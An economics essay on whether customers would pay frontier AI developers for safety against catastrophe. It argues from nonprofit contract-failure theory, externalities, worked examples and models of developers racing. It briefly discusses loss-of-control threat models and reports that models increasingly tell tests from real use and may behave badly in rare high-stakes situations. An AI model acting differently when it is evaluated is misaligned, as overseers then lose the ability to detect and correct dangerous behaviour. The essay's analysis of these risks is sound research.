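# Catastrophic AI Risk as Harm to Outsiders: Why Customers May Not Pay for Safety

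## Contract failure, nonprofit ownership and harm to outsiders

Contract failure occurs when a buyer or donor cannot tell whether they received what they paid for, so ordinary contracts do not protect them. In his 1980 article *The Role of Nonprofit Enterprise*, the legal scholar Henry Hansmann used this idea to explain why nonprofits run so many hospitals, universities and nursing homes when for-profit firms supply most other things. He argued that people trust a seller more when nobody in charge can keep the money saved by cheating.

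The theory bears on artificial intelligence because two of the leading frontier developers (the companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI models), OpenAI and Anthropic, have given a nonprofit or a trust power over the business. Both say that the arrangement keeps the company to a mission of benefiting humanity. Whether customers would reward a developer for that depends a good deal on what kind of problem AI safety is. It may be a problem of contract failure, or of outside harm, where a cost of a transaction falls on people who are not party to it. Economists call such a cost an externality.

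### Why a family might choose a nonprofit nursing home

A nonprofit may earn a profit, and many do, but it may not pay that profit to the people who control it, such as its directors, officers or members. It has to keep the money and spend it on its purpose. Hansmann (1981), in *Reforming Nonprofit Corporation Law*, called this rule the nondistribution constraint. The rule allows reasonable salaries and a reasonable return to people who supply capital. It rules out ordinary shares, because a share gives its owner both a vote and a claim on profits. Since there are no shareholders to choose the directors, the organisation's members, an outside body or the existing board must do so.

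A nursing home with 100 residents might promise two nurses on duty every night. The second nurse would cost $500 a night, or $182,500 a year. Markets serve buyers well when buyers can compare offers, agree on terms, and check afterwards that the seller kept to them. Here buyers cannot reliably check, because a resident may be too feeble or ill to judge the care, and relatives visit in the afternoon, when everything looks fine. Hwang and Lund (2025), in *Purpose and Nonprofit Enterprise*, repeat a complication from Hansmann's 1980 article, which is that an insurer often pays the bill and has less at stake in the quality of the care than the resident does.

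If a for-profit firm runs the home, its owner can quietly cancel the second nurse and keep the whole $182,500. Many owners would refuse, out of conscience or fear of scandal, but the temptation is large and the family knows about it.

If a nonprofit ran the same home, a director who cancelled the nurse would save the same money, but the nondistribution constraint would keep it inside the organisation. The director might still benefit indirectly, through a nicer office or easier budget meetings. Suppose those comforts are worth 5% of the saving, or about $9,000. Let s be the saving, k the share of it that the person deciding can enjoy, and c that person's guilt and risk from cheating, valued in dollars. The person cheats when k × s is greater than c. For the owner k is 1, and for the director it is 0.05, so anyone whose c lies between roughly $9,000 and $182,500 would cheat as an owner and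 stay honest as a director. The constraint doesn't make anyone kinder, so a person with no scruples and no fear of discovery would cheat under either form of ownership.

A family that reasons this way will prefer the nonprofit even at a higher fee. If the second nurse is worth $20 a day to them, and they expect the for-profit home to cancel her, they should accept a nonprofit fee up to $20 a day higher. That margin matters because nonprofits have weaknesses. They have no shareholders who could vote out a lazy management, and they find it harder to raise capital. State attorneys general are supposed to oversee them, but according to Hwang and Lund they generally lack the resources and the incentive to do it carefully. Hansmann did not dispute that nonprofits may waste money, but he argued that where buyers cannot check quality, the reassurance can be worth more than the waste. He used the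 word "patron" for anyone who supplies a nonprofit's income, whether customer or donor, and he applied the same reasoning to donors, who pay for help to strangers and rarely see it arrive.

Ownership of American hospitals and colleges broadly fits the theory of contract failure. According to figures collected by Hwang and Lund, for-profit firms own only 1,214 of the country's 6,093 hospitals and about 700 of its nearly 4,000 colleges and other post-secondary institutions. This is weak evidence that contract failure is the cause, however, because governments run about 1,100 of the hospitals, and nonprofits have tax advantages that would help them even if patients didn't care who owned a hospital.

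Hwang and Lund think contract failure explains less than scholars once hoped. A foundation owns 99.9% of Mahle, a German maker of car parts. A set of foundations owns IKEA, and a trust holds most of the votes at Hershey. Buyers can judge a bookcase or a chocolate bar without a foundation's reassurance. Even for universities, applicants can now learn much from rankings that they could not have found out in 1980. Hwang and Lund's explanation is that a sincere purpose gives managers direction and motivates staff, which partly makes up for the missing shareholders. Their examples show that nonprofit control can last for reasons unrelated to buyers' worries about quality. The examples leave open whether buyers value nonprofit control when quality is hard to judge. On that question, a 2008 study by Anup Malani and Guy David, which Hwang and Lund cite, is a bigger problem for Hansmann's theory.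 Malani and David examined nonprofits that mention their status in their advertising, and they argued against the idea that this status signals quality.

### A factory on a river

An example of harm to outsiders is a factory that makes ten million cardboard boxes a year, sells them for a dollar each and discharges its waste into a river. A treatment plant would cost $500,000 a year, or five cents a box. Without one, a town and a fishing business downstream lose $3 million a year. The customers are online shops in other parts of the country.

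Taking everyone together, the treatment plant is a bargain, because it prevents six dollars of damage for each dollar spent. But a shop that buys 100,000 boxes would pay $5,000 more a year for boxes that are no better. Suppose the factory publishes everything, including daily readings from the outflow pipe that an auditor vouches for, so the shop knows exactly what it is buying. The shop's willingness to pay, meaning the most extra it would pay to get the cleaner box, may still be close to zero, because the benefit goes to the townspeople, who don't buy boxes. Some shops will pay out of decency or because their own shoppers would object if they didn't, but how many do so has to be measured.

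Remedies for outside harm therefore work by making somebody pay. A government can tax the discharge, or a court can let the town sue. Either way the factory, and through its prices its customers, must internalise the harm, which means bearing its cost. The town could also pay for the treatment plant. None of these remedies requires the buyer to learn anything new about the box. A trustworthy public log of night staffing, by contrast, would solve most of the nursing-home family's problem, because the family already wants the nurse and is ready to pay for her.

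Contract failure is a problem of missing information, and outside harm is a problem of a missing payer.

Contract failure and harm to outsiders can occur together. A shop willing to pay five cents for a clean river would have to trust the factory to run the treatment plant, much as the family has to trust the nursing home. Some products, such as AI models, also raise the two problems through different features. Accuracy and privacy benefit the people who buy or use a model, but buyers often cannot check them. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) point out in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* that developers know what data they trained on, what safety problems came up and how their models did in internal tests, while people outside the company mostly do not. They describe a study in which models tuned to sound warm were 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors, such as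 giving unsafe medical advice. These models scored about the same on standard benchmarks as more reliable versions, so customers could not have detected the difference by comparing scores.

AI products can harm people who have never used them. For example, someone can use an image generator to make sexual pictures of a real person without consent. Bengio and colleagues call this a typical market failure because the cost of developing the product doesn't include the harm to society. They add that companies have less reason to invest in safety when the harm is diffuse, delayed or hard to trace.

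### Catastrophic AI risk and who would bear it

Bengio and colleagues define risk as "the combination of the probability and severity of a harm". Catastrophic AI risk is the chance that misuse or loss of control of AI causes very large harm, spread across the public. An earlier survey, *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), sorts similar risks into four categories: malicious use, the race between developers, organisational accidents and rogue AIs. The race and the accidents are best read as making misuse or loss of control more likely.

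Misuse at this scale mainly means using AI to help with biological or chemical weapons or with cyberattacks on critical systems. Bengio and colleagues report that OpenAI's o3 model outperformed 94% of domain experts at troubleshooting virology laboratory protocols. In 2025 several developers added safeguards to new models because they could not rule out that the models would help novices build such weapons. How much such help raises the real danger is disputed, because an attacker still needs materials, equipment and practical skill.

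Loss of control means that one or more AI systems operate outside anyone's control, and that regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. This could happen only if systems were able to undermine human control and tended to do so, and if people deployed them where they had the opportunity. Some experts think the result could be as bad as human extinction. Others find that implausible, either because they doubt that systems will ever have the necessary abilities or because they expect monitoring to catch dangerous behaviour in time. In February 2026 Bengio and colleagues judged that the systems available then could not cause a loss of control, but developers have since released considerably stronger models.

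An engineered pathogen or a failed power grid would harm people whether or not they subscribe to an AI service. Bengio and colleagues estimate that at least 700 million people use leading AI systems each week, though adoption was probably still below 10% across much of Africa, Asia and Latin America when they wrote. The number of people who use AI at all has since passed a billion, out of more than eight billion worldwide, and many of those users pay nothing. So most of the potential victims are non-customers: people who buy nothing from an AI developer but whom its systems could harm.

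The comparison with the factory is imperfect in one respect. The shops that bought the boxes were all far from the river, whereas an AI developer's customers would be among the victims of a catastrophe. The developer is more like a factory with a few customers living downstream. Those customers have some stake in keeping the water clean, but most of the people who drink it are not customers.

### Legal forms that frontier developers have used

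Google and Meta develop their models inside ordinary shareholder-owned companies, but OpenAI and Anthropic have tried other forms. OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit. In 2019 it set up a capped-profit subsidiary, which could pay investors a return up to a fixed limit, with anything above that going to the nonprofit. A 2025 restructuring removed the caps, and all shareholders now hold regular equity, according to Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure*. The subsidiary became a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company that must by law balance its shareholders' returns against a stated public purpose. According to OpenAI's *Built to benefit everyone*, the nonprofit, now the OpenAI Foundation, still controls the business. Neowin's *OpenAI cements new corporate structure for long-term AGI mission* put its stake at about 26%, worth some $130 billion at the time.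 The Foundation can hire the company's directors and halt the release of a model, according to the *November update* from the advocacy group behind Not For Private Gain. Anthropic, which former OpenAI employees founded in 2021, is also a public benefit corporation. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* describes a trust of five members with no financial interest in the company. They hold a special class of shares that lets them elect one of the company's five directors at first, then two, and eventually three, according to *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* in the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance. Because a public benefit corporation may pay profits to its shareholders, the nondistribution constraint now binds OpenAI's Foundation but not the company that sells the models, and it has never applied to Anthropic.

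## The argument step by step, with a worked example

The sceptical argument about nonprofit control of AI developers is an argument about sales. It runs as follows:

1. The nonprofit form wins a seller customers only if buyers value some quality of the product and cannot check whether they are getting it.
2. Safety from catastrophe mostly benefits non-customers.
3. Buyers will pay little for a benefit that goes mostly to other people.
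4. Therefore the nonprofit form wins a developer few customers on account of catastrophic safety.

The claim about what the form is good for comes from the theory of contract failure. The claim about who benefits from catastrophic safety rests mainly on the fact that most of the world's people buy nothing from any given developer. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 272 specialists from 37 countries on 24 kinds of AI risk. It concludes that a developer that slows down to invest in safety puts itself at a direct competitive disadvantage, while the benefit goes to society at large. The claim that buyers pay little for other people's benefit is the easiest to dispute, because it is about how people behave.

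### A founder who gives up the profits

In *Not-for-profit entrepreneurs*, Glaeser and Shleifer (2001) built a small model of the case in which being a nonprofit does win customers. They wanted to explain why even a self-interested founder might start a nonprofit when she could own a business and keep the profits.

In the model, the founder first chooses a legal form, then sells the product and collects the money, and only then decides how good to make it. Buyers cannot sue over poor quality because a court has no way to verify it. They can protect themselves only by working out how far each kind of founder will cut corners and offering a lower price to the kind that will cut more.

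As in the nursing home, cutting corners saves money but troubles the founder's conscience or hurts her reputation. The founder of a nonprofit can take the savings only as comforts at work, which she values less than cash, so she cuts fewer corners. Buyers expect this and pay her more.

For example, take a nursery that sells one place for a year, and suppose that:

- Parents would pay $10,000 for a place of quality 3, the best possible, and less for each point short of that.
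- Quality 1 costs $500 to provide, quality 2 costs $2,000 and quality 3 costs $4,500.
- Each point short of 3 costs the founder $1,000 in guilt and lost reputation.
- A dollar of comforts is worth 50 cents to her.

An owner would deliver quality 1, because raising it to 2 would cost her another $1,500 and spare her only $1,000 of guilt. To the founder of a nonprofit, the same $1,500 feels like $750, so she raises quality to 2. She stops there because the next step costs $2,500, which feels like $1,250, more than the guilt it would spare her.

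Which form she prefers depends on how much the parents care about quality:

| Value to parents of one point of quality | Price, for-profit | Price, nonprofit | Founder's net gain, for-profit | Founder's net gain, nonprofit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | $10,000 | $10,000 | $7,500 | $3,000 |
| $1,000 | $8,000 | $9,000 | $5,500 | $2,500 |
| $3,000 | $4,000 | $7,000 | $1,500 | $1,500 |
| $3,500 | $3,000 | $6,500 | $500 | $1,250 |

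In the bottom row, the for-profit nursery can charge only $3,000 because parents expect it to fall two points short. After subtracting $500 of costs and $2,000 of guilt, the owner comes out $500 ahead. The nonprofit charges $6,500 and spends $2,000 on care. The remaining $4,500 goes on comforts worth $2,250 to the founder, or $1,250 after subtracting $1,000 of guilt.

In this example, the founder switches to the nonprofit form once a point of quality is worth more than $3,000 to the parents. Glaeser and Shleifer prove that their general model also has a single threshold. Founders choose the nonprofit form when buyers value hidden quality more than that, and choose to own the business when buyers value it less.

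The same weak incentives help to explain why nonprofits may waste money. SIOE, a society of economists who study institutions and organisations, notes in its account of the model that a manager with little to gain from cheating also has little to gain from thrift. Glaeser and Shleifer add that the threshold rises with the profits available, since a nonprofit founder must take more of her reward in comforts as profits grow. They infer that a very profitable firm is unlikely to be a nonprofit. By this reasoning, a developer that expects enormous profits would tend to avoid the nonprofit form, whatever its customers thought about safety.

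### The same model when strangers get the benefit

Now suppose that "quality" in the model means protecting the public from a catastrophe. The parents get almost nothing from that protection, so the nursery falls in the top row of the table. It can charge $10,000 under either form, and the founder is $4,500 worse off if she gives up ownership.

She still provides quality 2 at the nonprofit and quality 1 at the for-profit, because her choice depends on her conscience and on what she can do with the money, and the parents have already paid. So the sceptical argument is compatible with the view that nonprofit control makes a developer safer. Such a developer might well be safer than its rivals without gaining any customers as a result.

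Glaeser and Shleifer say that their result holds only if cheating hurts the buyer (or an employee or donor), makes money, and has some nonfinancial downside. Skimping on protection against catastrophe clearly makes money, and it may well weigh on the conscience. But it does little harm to the buyer in particular. Employees and donors may care more than buyers do, and some of them may be willing to pay for safety.

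Suppose the exact risk from each AI model were public and undisputed, like the factory's published readings. No developer would then need a special legal form to reassure anyone. Glaeser and Shleifer discuss diamonds as a similar case. Diamond merchants do not need to be nonprofits, because the Gemological Institute of America can certify the stones. The institute is itself a nonprofit, presumably so that buyers will trust its certificates.

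The economics of accidents gives a clear answer to whether customers would pay for safety they could see, because it treats victims who are strangers to a firm separately from victims who are its customers. *Economic Analysis of Accident Law* (Shavell 2002) gives an example in which an accident causes the victim 100 in harm. With no precautions, the chance of an accident is 15%. Precautions costing 3 lower it to 10%, and precautions costing 6 lower it to 8%. Spending 3 is best for society as a whole because it reduces expected harm by 5, while spending another 3 would reduce it by only 2 more. But if the victims are strangers and the law does not make the firm compensate them, the firm takes no precautions, because they would cost it money and bring it no benefit.

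Shavell (2008) explains in *Liability for accidents* that if the victims are instead customers who know the risks perfectly, they will pay less for a risky product, so the firm takes the right amount of care even without legal liability. In the example, informed customers would pay 5 more for a product with the precautions that cost 3, so the firm would gain 2 by adding them.

Perfect information therefore protects customers but not strangers, unless it reaches a court, a regulator or someone else who can make the firm act on it. The rest of the argument depends on how much customers care about strangers.

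### A $2 billion safety programme

Suppose a developer could run a safety programme that costs $2 billion a year and cuts the yearly chance of a $10 trillion catastrophe by 0.1 percentage point. These figures are hypothetical, but the loss is near the top of the range that Saeri and colleagues told their experts to count as catastrophic, which ran from $100 billion to $10 trillion or more.

The programme cuts the chance of losing $10 trillion by 0.1 percentage point. That is worth $10 billion a year to the world, five times what the programme costs. The benefit comes to $1.25 a year for each of 8 billion people.

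If the developer has 50 million paying customers, it needs $40 a year from each of them. One customer's $40 buys $200 of expected benefit, and nearly all of it goes to other people. Her own share is $200 divided by 8 billion, or about a forty-millionth of a dollar. A customer who cared only about herself would move to a rival that charged $40 less, or to one that spent the $40 on a more capable model.

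Most people do care about strangers to some extent. Let a be the weight that the customer gives to a stranger's loss compared with her own. If a is 1, she would give up a dollar to save a stranger a dollar, and if a is 0, she would give up nothing. She also has to decide whether to believe the developer. Let q be the probability, in her view, that the developer really spends the money on safety. Her $40 is then worth a × q × $200 to her, and she pays when

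a × q × 200 ≥ 40, which is the same as a × q ≥ 0.2.

The table gives the value that she would put on her $40 contribution:

| | q = 0.3 | q = 0.6 | q = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| a = 0.1 | $6 | $12 | $20 |
| a = 0.5 | $30 | $60 | $100 |

A customer with a = 0.1 does not pay, however much she trusts the developer, because even complete trust makes the contribution worth only $20 to her. The sceptical argument is about customers like her, and a nonprofit board would not change her decision.

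A customer with a = 0.5 keeps her $40 if she thinks there is a 30% chance that the money will go to safety, but she pays if a nonprofit board or a credible trust raises that chance to 60%. She has the same problem as the family choosing a nursing home. So contract failure applies again to buyers who care enough about others, which in this example means those whose a is above 0.2.

Such buyers may be rare. Someone with a = 0.5 should be willing to give to any charity that does more than two dollars of good per dollar received, and to keep giving until the loss began to hurt. Few people do this. Even a = 0.1 is generous by this standard. But people may care far more about some strangers, such as their grandchildren's generation, than about others. How much buyers actually pay to spare other people harm is an empirical question.

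The threshold of 0.2 is the cost of the programme divided by its benefit, and the number of customers cancels out. If the programme cost $200 million, the threshold would be 0.02, and the customer with a = 0.1 would pay once q reached 0.2. A loss a hundred times as large, as there might be if the catastrophe ended civilisation, would lower the original threshold to 0.002. In theory, someone who cares only slightly about strangers should then pay her $40.

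This seems to be the weakest point in the sceptical argument, because many people who worry about AI have a loss of that size in mind. A sceptic can answer that concern for others does not grow in proportion to the number of victims, so *a* shrinks as the catastrophe gets bigger, and that nobody knows how to measure a change of 0.1 percentage point in the chance of something that has never happened. A customer who is sure that the developer is honest might still doubt that the programme works, and no legal form can reassure her about that.

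Even buyers who care will pay for less safety than the world as a whole would want. A customer with a = 0.5 and complete trust stops paying once another dollar of safety spending does less than two dollars of good, although strangers would gain from more. Besley and Ghatak (2007) found something similar in a model of companies that support a good cause. Buyers who care about the cause choose those companies, and indifferent buyers lose nothing. But the companies do only as much good as people would have done through voluntary giving, which is too little.

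In Glaeser and Shleifer's model, nonprofits can also serve the buyers who care about hidden quality while for-profit firms serve the rest. A nursery can serve such buyers at a small scale. This would be harder for the developer in the example, because its safety programme costs $2 billion however many customers it has. If only a tenth of the 50 million customers care enough to stay, each has to pay $400 a year. The benefit to the world is still five times the cost, but $400 is a large surcharge for a household.

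### Customers are potential victims too

Because customers would be among the victims, they have a reason to want a catastrophe prevented. Saeri and colleagues asked their experts to rate how vulnerable different groups are to each of 24 AI risks, on a scale from 1 to 5. The experts rated AI users and affected members of the public most vulnerable, with a median of 4 or 5 on nearly all the risks. They mostly rated developers 3 or 4. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), which models the race to build artificial general intelligence, makes the related assumption that a catastrophe hits every competitor alike, whereas in the textbook case of outside harm a third party bears all the harm.

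These ratings measure how exposed each group is, but not how much of the total loss falls on a given developer's customers. In the worked example, if all 50 million customers paid, each would receive $1.25 of protection a year for their $40. Together they would receive $62.5 million, or about 0.6% of the benefit. Paying customers are probably richer than the average person and so have more to lose, but they would have to lose 32 times as much for their own benefit to cover the programme's cost.

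A group of 1.6 billion average people, acting together, would get back the full $2 billion. The number of AI users is not vastly smaller, but they are spread across several competing developers, and many pay nothing.

If the catastrophe is a hundred times as large, each customer's share of the benefit is $125 a year, so all 50 million would be better off if they all paid. But each would be better off still if the others paid and she bought the cheaper product, because her own $40 reduces her own expected loss by far less than a cent. The customers would need some way to bind one another to pay, which a nonprofit board does not provide.

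Rival developers would also lose. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) argues that one careless AI company could devastate the whole industry, much as the accident at Three Mile Island did lasting damage to nuclear power. A company that cuts corners therefore imposes part of the risk on its competitors, which gives them a reason to police it. The industry has a shared interest in safety, but this would not make any one company's safety easier to sell.

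### A buyer as large as a state

A government that buys AI services has a much larger stake than a household, because it can count the losses of its whole population. The United States has about 4% of the world's people. If the loss were spread evenly, Americans would receive about $425 million a year of the programme's $10 billion benefit.

That is far more than a forty-millionth of a dollar, but only about a fifth of the cost. A government that cared only about its own citizens would contribute up to $425 million if others paid the rest. Acting alone, it would fund only safety work that brought the world at least $24 of benefit per dollar spent.

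The result depends on how the loss is distributed. The United States produces roughly a quarter of the world's output. If the catastrophe destroyed wealth in proportion to income, the American share of the benefit would be about $2.5 billion, enough to justify the United States paying for the whole programme alone. If the catastrophe mainly killed people, the American share would be closer to 4%, in line with its population, though the total benefit would probably be much larger. Either way, a few large states together would benefit enough to justify paying for the programme.

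A government might also find the nonprofit form useful. Glaeser and Shleifer suggest that governments that are bad at monitoring contracts will tend to deal with nonprofits. An agency that wanted a safe model but could not tell whether a model was safe might prefer a developer whose controllers do not profit from cheating. But a government can also insist on inspections before it buys, or pass a law that binds every developer, including those it buys nothing from.

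### Safety work that also improves the product

Catastrophe is only one of the harms that AI can do, and customers would pay to avoid some of the others. Bengio and colleagues sort AI risks by cause, into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks such as job losses. For the question of who will pay, that grouping is not much help. It puts unreliable answers and loss of control together as malfunctions, although a wrong answer mostly hurts the person who asked and a loss of control could hurt everyone. It is more useful here to sort harms by who bears them:

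| Harm | Who mostly bears it | What the customer would pay to avoid it |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers, such as bad medical advice | The user | A good deal, if she trusted the seller |
| Leak of personal information | The person it concerns, who may not be the user | Something, mostly for her own data |
| Break-in through a company's AI system | The company, then its customers and partners | Up to the company's own loss |
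| Unfair rejection of a job or loan applicant | The applicant | Little, unless the law or bad publicity makes the employer or lender care |
| Deliberate disinformation or fake sexual images | The target and the public | Nothing, where the customer is the one making them |
| Catastrophe | Everyone, mostly non-customers | Little, unless she cares a lot about strangers |

Contract failure is most serious at the top of the table, where a developer could charge more if customers had reason to trust it. Further down, the person harmed is less and less likely to be the customer.

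The middle rows are mixed cases. *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of AI's social costs, points out that a leak of sensitive information harms the individual much more than it harms firms or their customers, and is in a sense irreversible. A company buying an AI service for its staff or clients would therefore tend to pay for less privacy than those people would want.

*The Security Cost of Intelligence* (2026) puts the break-in case into a formula. Let p be the chance of a breach, L the loss to the company that uses the AI, and e the extra damage to outsiders for each dollar the company loses. The total expected damage is (1 + e) × p × L, but the company considers only p × L. For example, if a breach has a 1% chance of happening and would cost the company $10 million, the company will pay up to $100,000 to rule it out. If outsiders would lose three times as much as the company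 (e = 3), ruling it out is worth $400,000 to everyone together. The company would therefore not buy a $250,000 safeguard that ruled out the breach, even though the total benefit would exceed the cost.

*Taxing Artificial Intelligence* counts the fear of an AI catastrophe, and society's response to that fear, as harms to people today, whether or not a catastrophe ever happens. It adds that developers often benefit from saying their models are more powerful than others, which can feed the fear. Customers bear some of this harm, but so does everyone else, so it gives customers little extra reason to pay for safety.

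A serious reply to the sceptical argument is that harms in different rows sometimes have the same remedy. A company that lets an AI agent work in its systems wants the agent to follow instructions, report its mistakes and resist attempts to hijack it. Research that achieves this may also make a loss of control less likely. If so, the company pays for its own benefit, and the public also gets some protection.

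Suppose the $2 billion programme in the worked example also improves the product, and each customer values the improvement at $30 a year. If a customer can see the improvement, she pays when 30 + a × q × 200 is at least 40. The customer with a = 0.1, who would not have paid before however much she trusted the developer, now pays if q is at least 0.5. If she cannot see the improvement, she has to take the developer's word for that too, and she pays only if q is at least 0.8. In both cases her trust in the developer matters again, so the nonprofit form might win the sale.

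This works only if the two benefits are hard to separate. If a rival can provide the $30 improvement for $15 and leave out everything that protects only strangers, most customers will go to the rival. The benefits are probably easier to separate for some dangers than for others.

Protection against misuse looks fairly easy to separate from what customers value, because much of it does nothing for an honest customer or makes the product slightly worse. Bengio and colleagues report that filters on dangerous requests use extra computing power, and that enforcement based on monitoring users can hinder legitimate safety research. Attempts to make a model "unlearn" dangerous knowledge can damage its other abilities. Few customers want help with a biological weapon, and the rest gain nothing directly from a model that refuses to give it. In Glaeser and Shleifer's terms, a point of this kind of quality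 may have negative value to the buyer.

Protection against loss of control overlaps more with what customers want, since an agent that ignores instructions is annoying to use well before it becomes dangerous. However, customers can reward only the behaviour they see. Bengio and colleagues report that models have become better at telling a test from real use, so dangerous abilities may go unnoticed before release. A model could reliably do everything a customer asks and still behave badly in a rare situation with much higher stakes. A developer that wanted only to please its customers would have little reason to look for such failures.

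## Models of safety spending when developers compete

A developer that spends money or time on safety can lose ground to a rival that doesn't. Several formal models of this competition predict different levels of safety. Much of the difference comes from their assumptions about who loses when something goes wrong, whether the developer's customers, the developers themselves, or outsiders.

### When paying clients bear the harm

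Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, studies a case in which the market does produce some safety. One company provides a language model to several firms that compete with each other, such as travel agencies that use it to answer travellers' questions. The language model lowers the agencies' costs, but it also makes mistakes. It might give a traveller bad legal advice about cancelling a booking, for example, and damage the agency's reputation. The players move in this order:

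1. The provider decides how much to spend on safety.
2. Each client firm bargains with the provider over the fee.
3. Each client decides how much to spend on extra safety training for its own use.
4. The clients decide how much to produce, and the market sets their prices.

Only the clients pay for accidents, through lost reputation or fines. They invest in safety because fewer accidents mean lower costs, which help them take business from rivals. Tsoy finds that clients generally spend more on safety than would maximise the industry's total profits, because part of each client's gain comes from sales its rivals lose.

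The provider doesn't pay for accidents, but it can still profit from safety because clients will pay higher fees for a safer model. However, it has to spend the money before bargaining starts, and the clients then keep part of the gain. Suppose extra training would cost the provider $8 million and be worth $3 million to each of four clients, who cannot do the training themselves. The training is worthwhile because the clients would gain $12 million in total. But if each client splits its gain evenly with the provider, fees rise by only $6 million and the provider doesn't do the training. The clients would be better off if each paid a little over $500,000 more, but they bargain separately and nobody arranges it. With six clients, the provider would collect $9 million and go ahead. The provider in Tsoy's model likewise invests more when it has more clients, because one round of training serves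 them all.

A nonprofit provider would have no special advantage here, because clients know how much the provider has spent on safety before they agree on a fee. The provider underinvests because it cannot collect enough from people who want safety.

Tsoy restricts the model to "lower-impact errors" and leaves out catastrophic risks. In the model, accidents become steadily rarer as the firms buy more safety training data, and each accident causes a business client a loss. A catastrophe that harmed outsiders would affect the clients' decisions only if someone fined or blamed them for it. When Tsoy includes harm to the clients' own customers that no fine covers, the level of safety that would be best for society changes, but the firms spend the same as before. So the model gives good reason to expect firms to spend on preventing harms that their clients bear, but little reason to expect this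 for other harms.

### When the developers bear the harm themselves

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents an early model of a race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability drawn at random between 0 and a maximum μ, and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. The team with the highest score, which is its capability minus its safety level, wins. The winner's AI succeeds with a probability equal to its safety level and otherwise causes a disaster. A team gets 1 if its own AI succeeds, 1 − e if another team's AI succeeds, and 0 if there is a disaster, where e is "enmity", or how much a team minds losing.

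Suppose that no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. A team that lowers its safety level s by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/μ, and winning instead of losing is worth s × e to it. The cost is an extra chance ε of disaster in the cases where it would have won anyway, which is one case in n if there are n teams. The team stops cutting when the gain equals the cost:

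s × e / μ = 1 / n, which gives s = μ / (e × n), up to a maximum of 1.

With two teams, μ = 1 and e = 1, each team chooses a safety level of 0.5, and the chance of disaster is 50%. With five teams, it is 80%. Two teams that mind losing only half as much (e = 0.5) choose complete safety. Armstrong and colleagues were surprised to find that giving teams more information increases the danger. In the first example, the chance of disaster rises from 50% to 67% if each team learns its own capability, because a team that knows it is weak takes more risks.

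This model includes no outsiders. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) points out that giving every team a payoff of 0 after a disaster implies that the disaster affects them all equally. *To regulate or not* (2019), another race model, instead assumes that only the developer that skips safety steps to save time risks a setback.

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* examines what happens when the shared loss is enormous. The model's two players are sovereign states, though the paper also applies the reasoning to companies. Suppose that artificial general intelligence (AGI) is worth 100 to whoever deploys it first and nothing to the other player. Deploying it costs 10. There is a 60% chance that it is safe, and a catastrophe would cost each player 200. The expected payoffs are:

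- for the player that deploys first, 0.6 × 100 − 0.4 × 200 − 10 = −30
- for the player that waits, −0.4 × 200 = −80

Both players would rather be first, although both would be better off if nobody deployed and each got 0. If the catastrophe were ten times as bad, the payoffs would be −750 for the leader and −800 for the follower, and going first would still be better by 50. The expected loss from the catastrophe is the same for both players, so it cancels out when they compare leading with following.

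The paper calls the range of prizes for which players deploy at an expected loss the "suicide region". In the example it runs from about 17 to 150, and a larger catastrophe makes it wider. A planner who cared only about the two players would wait until the prize was worth about 283. Because this leaves out everyone else, the gap between the race and what would be best for the world is even larger.

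In this model, developers race even though they know a catastrophe would hurt them as much as anyone, so harm to outsiders is not the only reason for racing. If the model is right, making developers bear their share of a catastrophe would not be enough to slow them down.

The result depends heavily on an assumption about the rival. If one player holds back, the other deploys just as soon and just as unsafely, so holding back prevents nothing. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, relax this. Their two firms can speed up or slow down at any moment, and each can see what the other is doing. Safety research advances at a steady rate. When the leading firm's capabilities run ahead of it, both firms risk a disaster that would end their profits for good. The likely behaviour then depends on how dangerous it is to run ahead:

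- If the danger is low, the firms race.
- If it is high, the leader waits for safety research to catch up.
- In between, either pattern can last, because each firm's best choice depends on what it expects from the other.

In this model, firms that care only about profit do hold back if the shared danger is large enough. Fudenberg and Koh add that restraint would be easier to sustain if the firms counted any of society's losses as their own.

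Mutual restraint is harder to sustain when firms can hide what they have built. Fudenberg and Koh find that a lag between developing a capability and releasing it makes cheating more attractive, because the cheater can build a longer lead before its rival responds. In their earlier model, *Racing to Ruin* (2026), a firm that stops cannot start again. Both firms may race until disaster strikes if each learns too slowly that the other has stopped, and they are certain to do so if each thinks its rival is quite likely to be the kind that never stops.

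A developer's legal form could conceivably matter here, for reasons unrelated to customers. A rival might be more likely to believe a company's promise to stop if the people who control the company don't profit from breaking it. None of these models tests that idea.

### How much of the racing comes from the prize

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, tries to measure what drives a race among three developers. Each divides its computing power among research on stronger models, safety research and serving customers. A catastrophe at any one of them destroys the business of all three. The race begins when an AI can automate machine-learning engineering and ends when one surpasses human scientists in every field.

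Developers in this model have two main reasons to hurry. Arriving early improves a developer's odds of winning a commercial prize. A developer also counts only part of the danger that its own speed adds, because the rest falls on its rivals. Gan removes these reasons one at a time and compares the results with a common rule that sets the same research share for every developer:

| Situation | Share of computing power spent on research | Chance of catastrophe |
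|---|---|---|
| All three race | 50% | 75% |
| Each developer counts all the danger it adds, but the prize remains | 3.1% | 33% |
| No prize for arriving early | 0.33% | 12% |
| Common rule | 0.06% | 6% |

Removing either reason helps a lot, and removing the prize helps more. Averaged over the two orders of removal, the prize accounts for about 65% of the difference between racing and the common rule.

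These numbers illustrate a scenario and do not estimate the real danger. The 75% comes from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan then chose the strength of the contest so that the developers would spend half their computing power on research. If the chance of catastrophe in an all-out race is 25% instead, the prize accounts for only about 44% of the difference. Losses to anyone other than the developers don't count, even under the common rule.

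The model is more useful for seeing what happens when one developer tries to be careful alone. If that developer cuts its research to the level of the common rule, its two rivals cut theirs only from 50% to 35%, and the chance of catastrophe falls to 57%. This achieves 27% of the improvement the common rule would bring.

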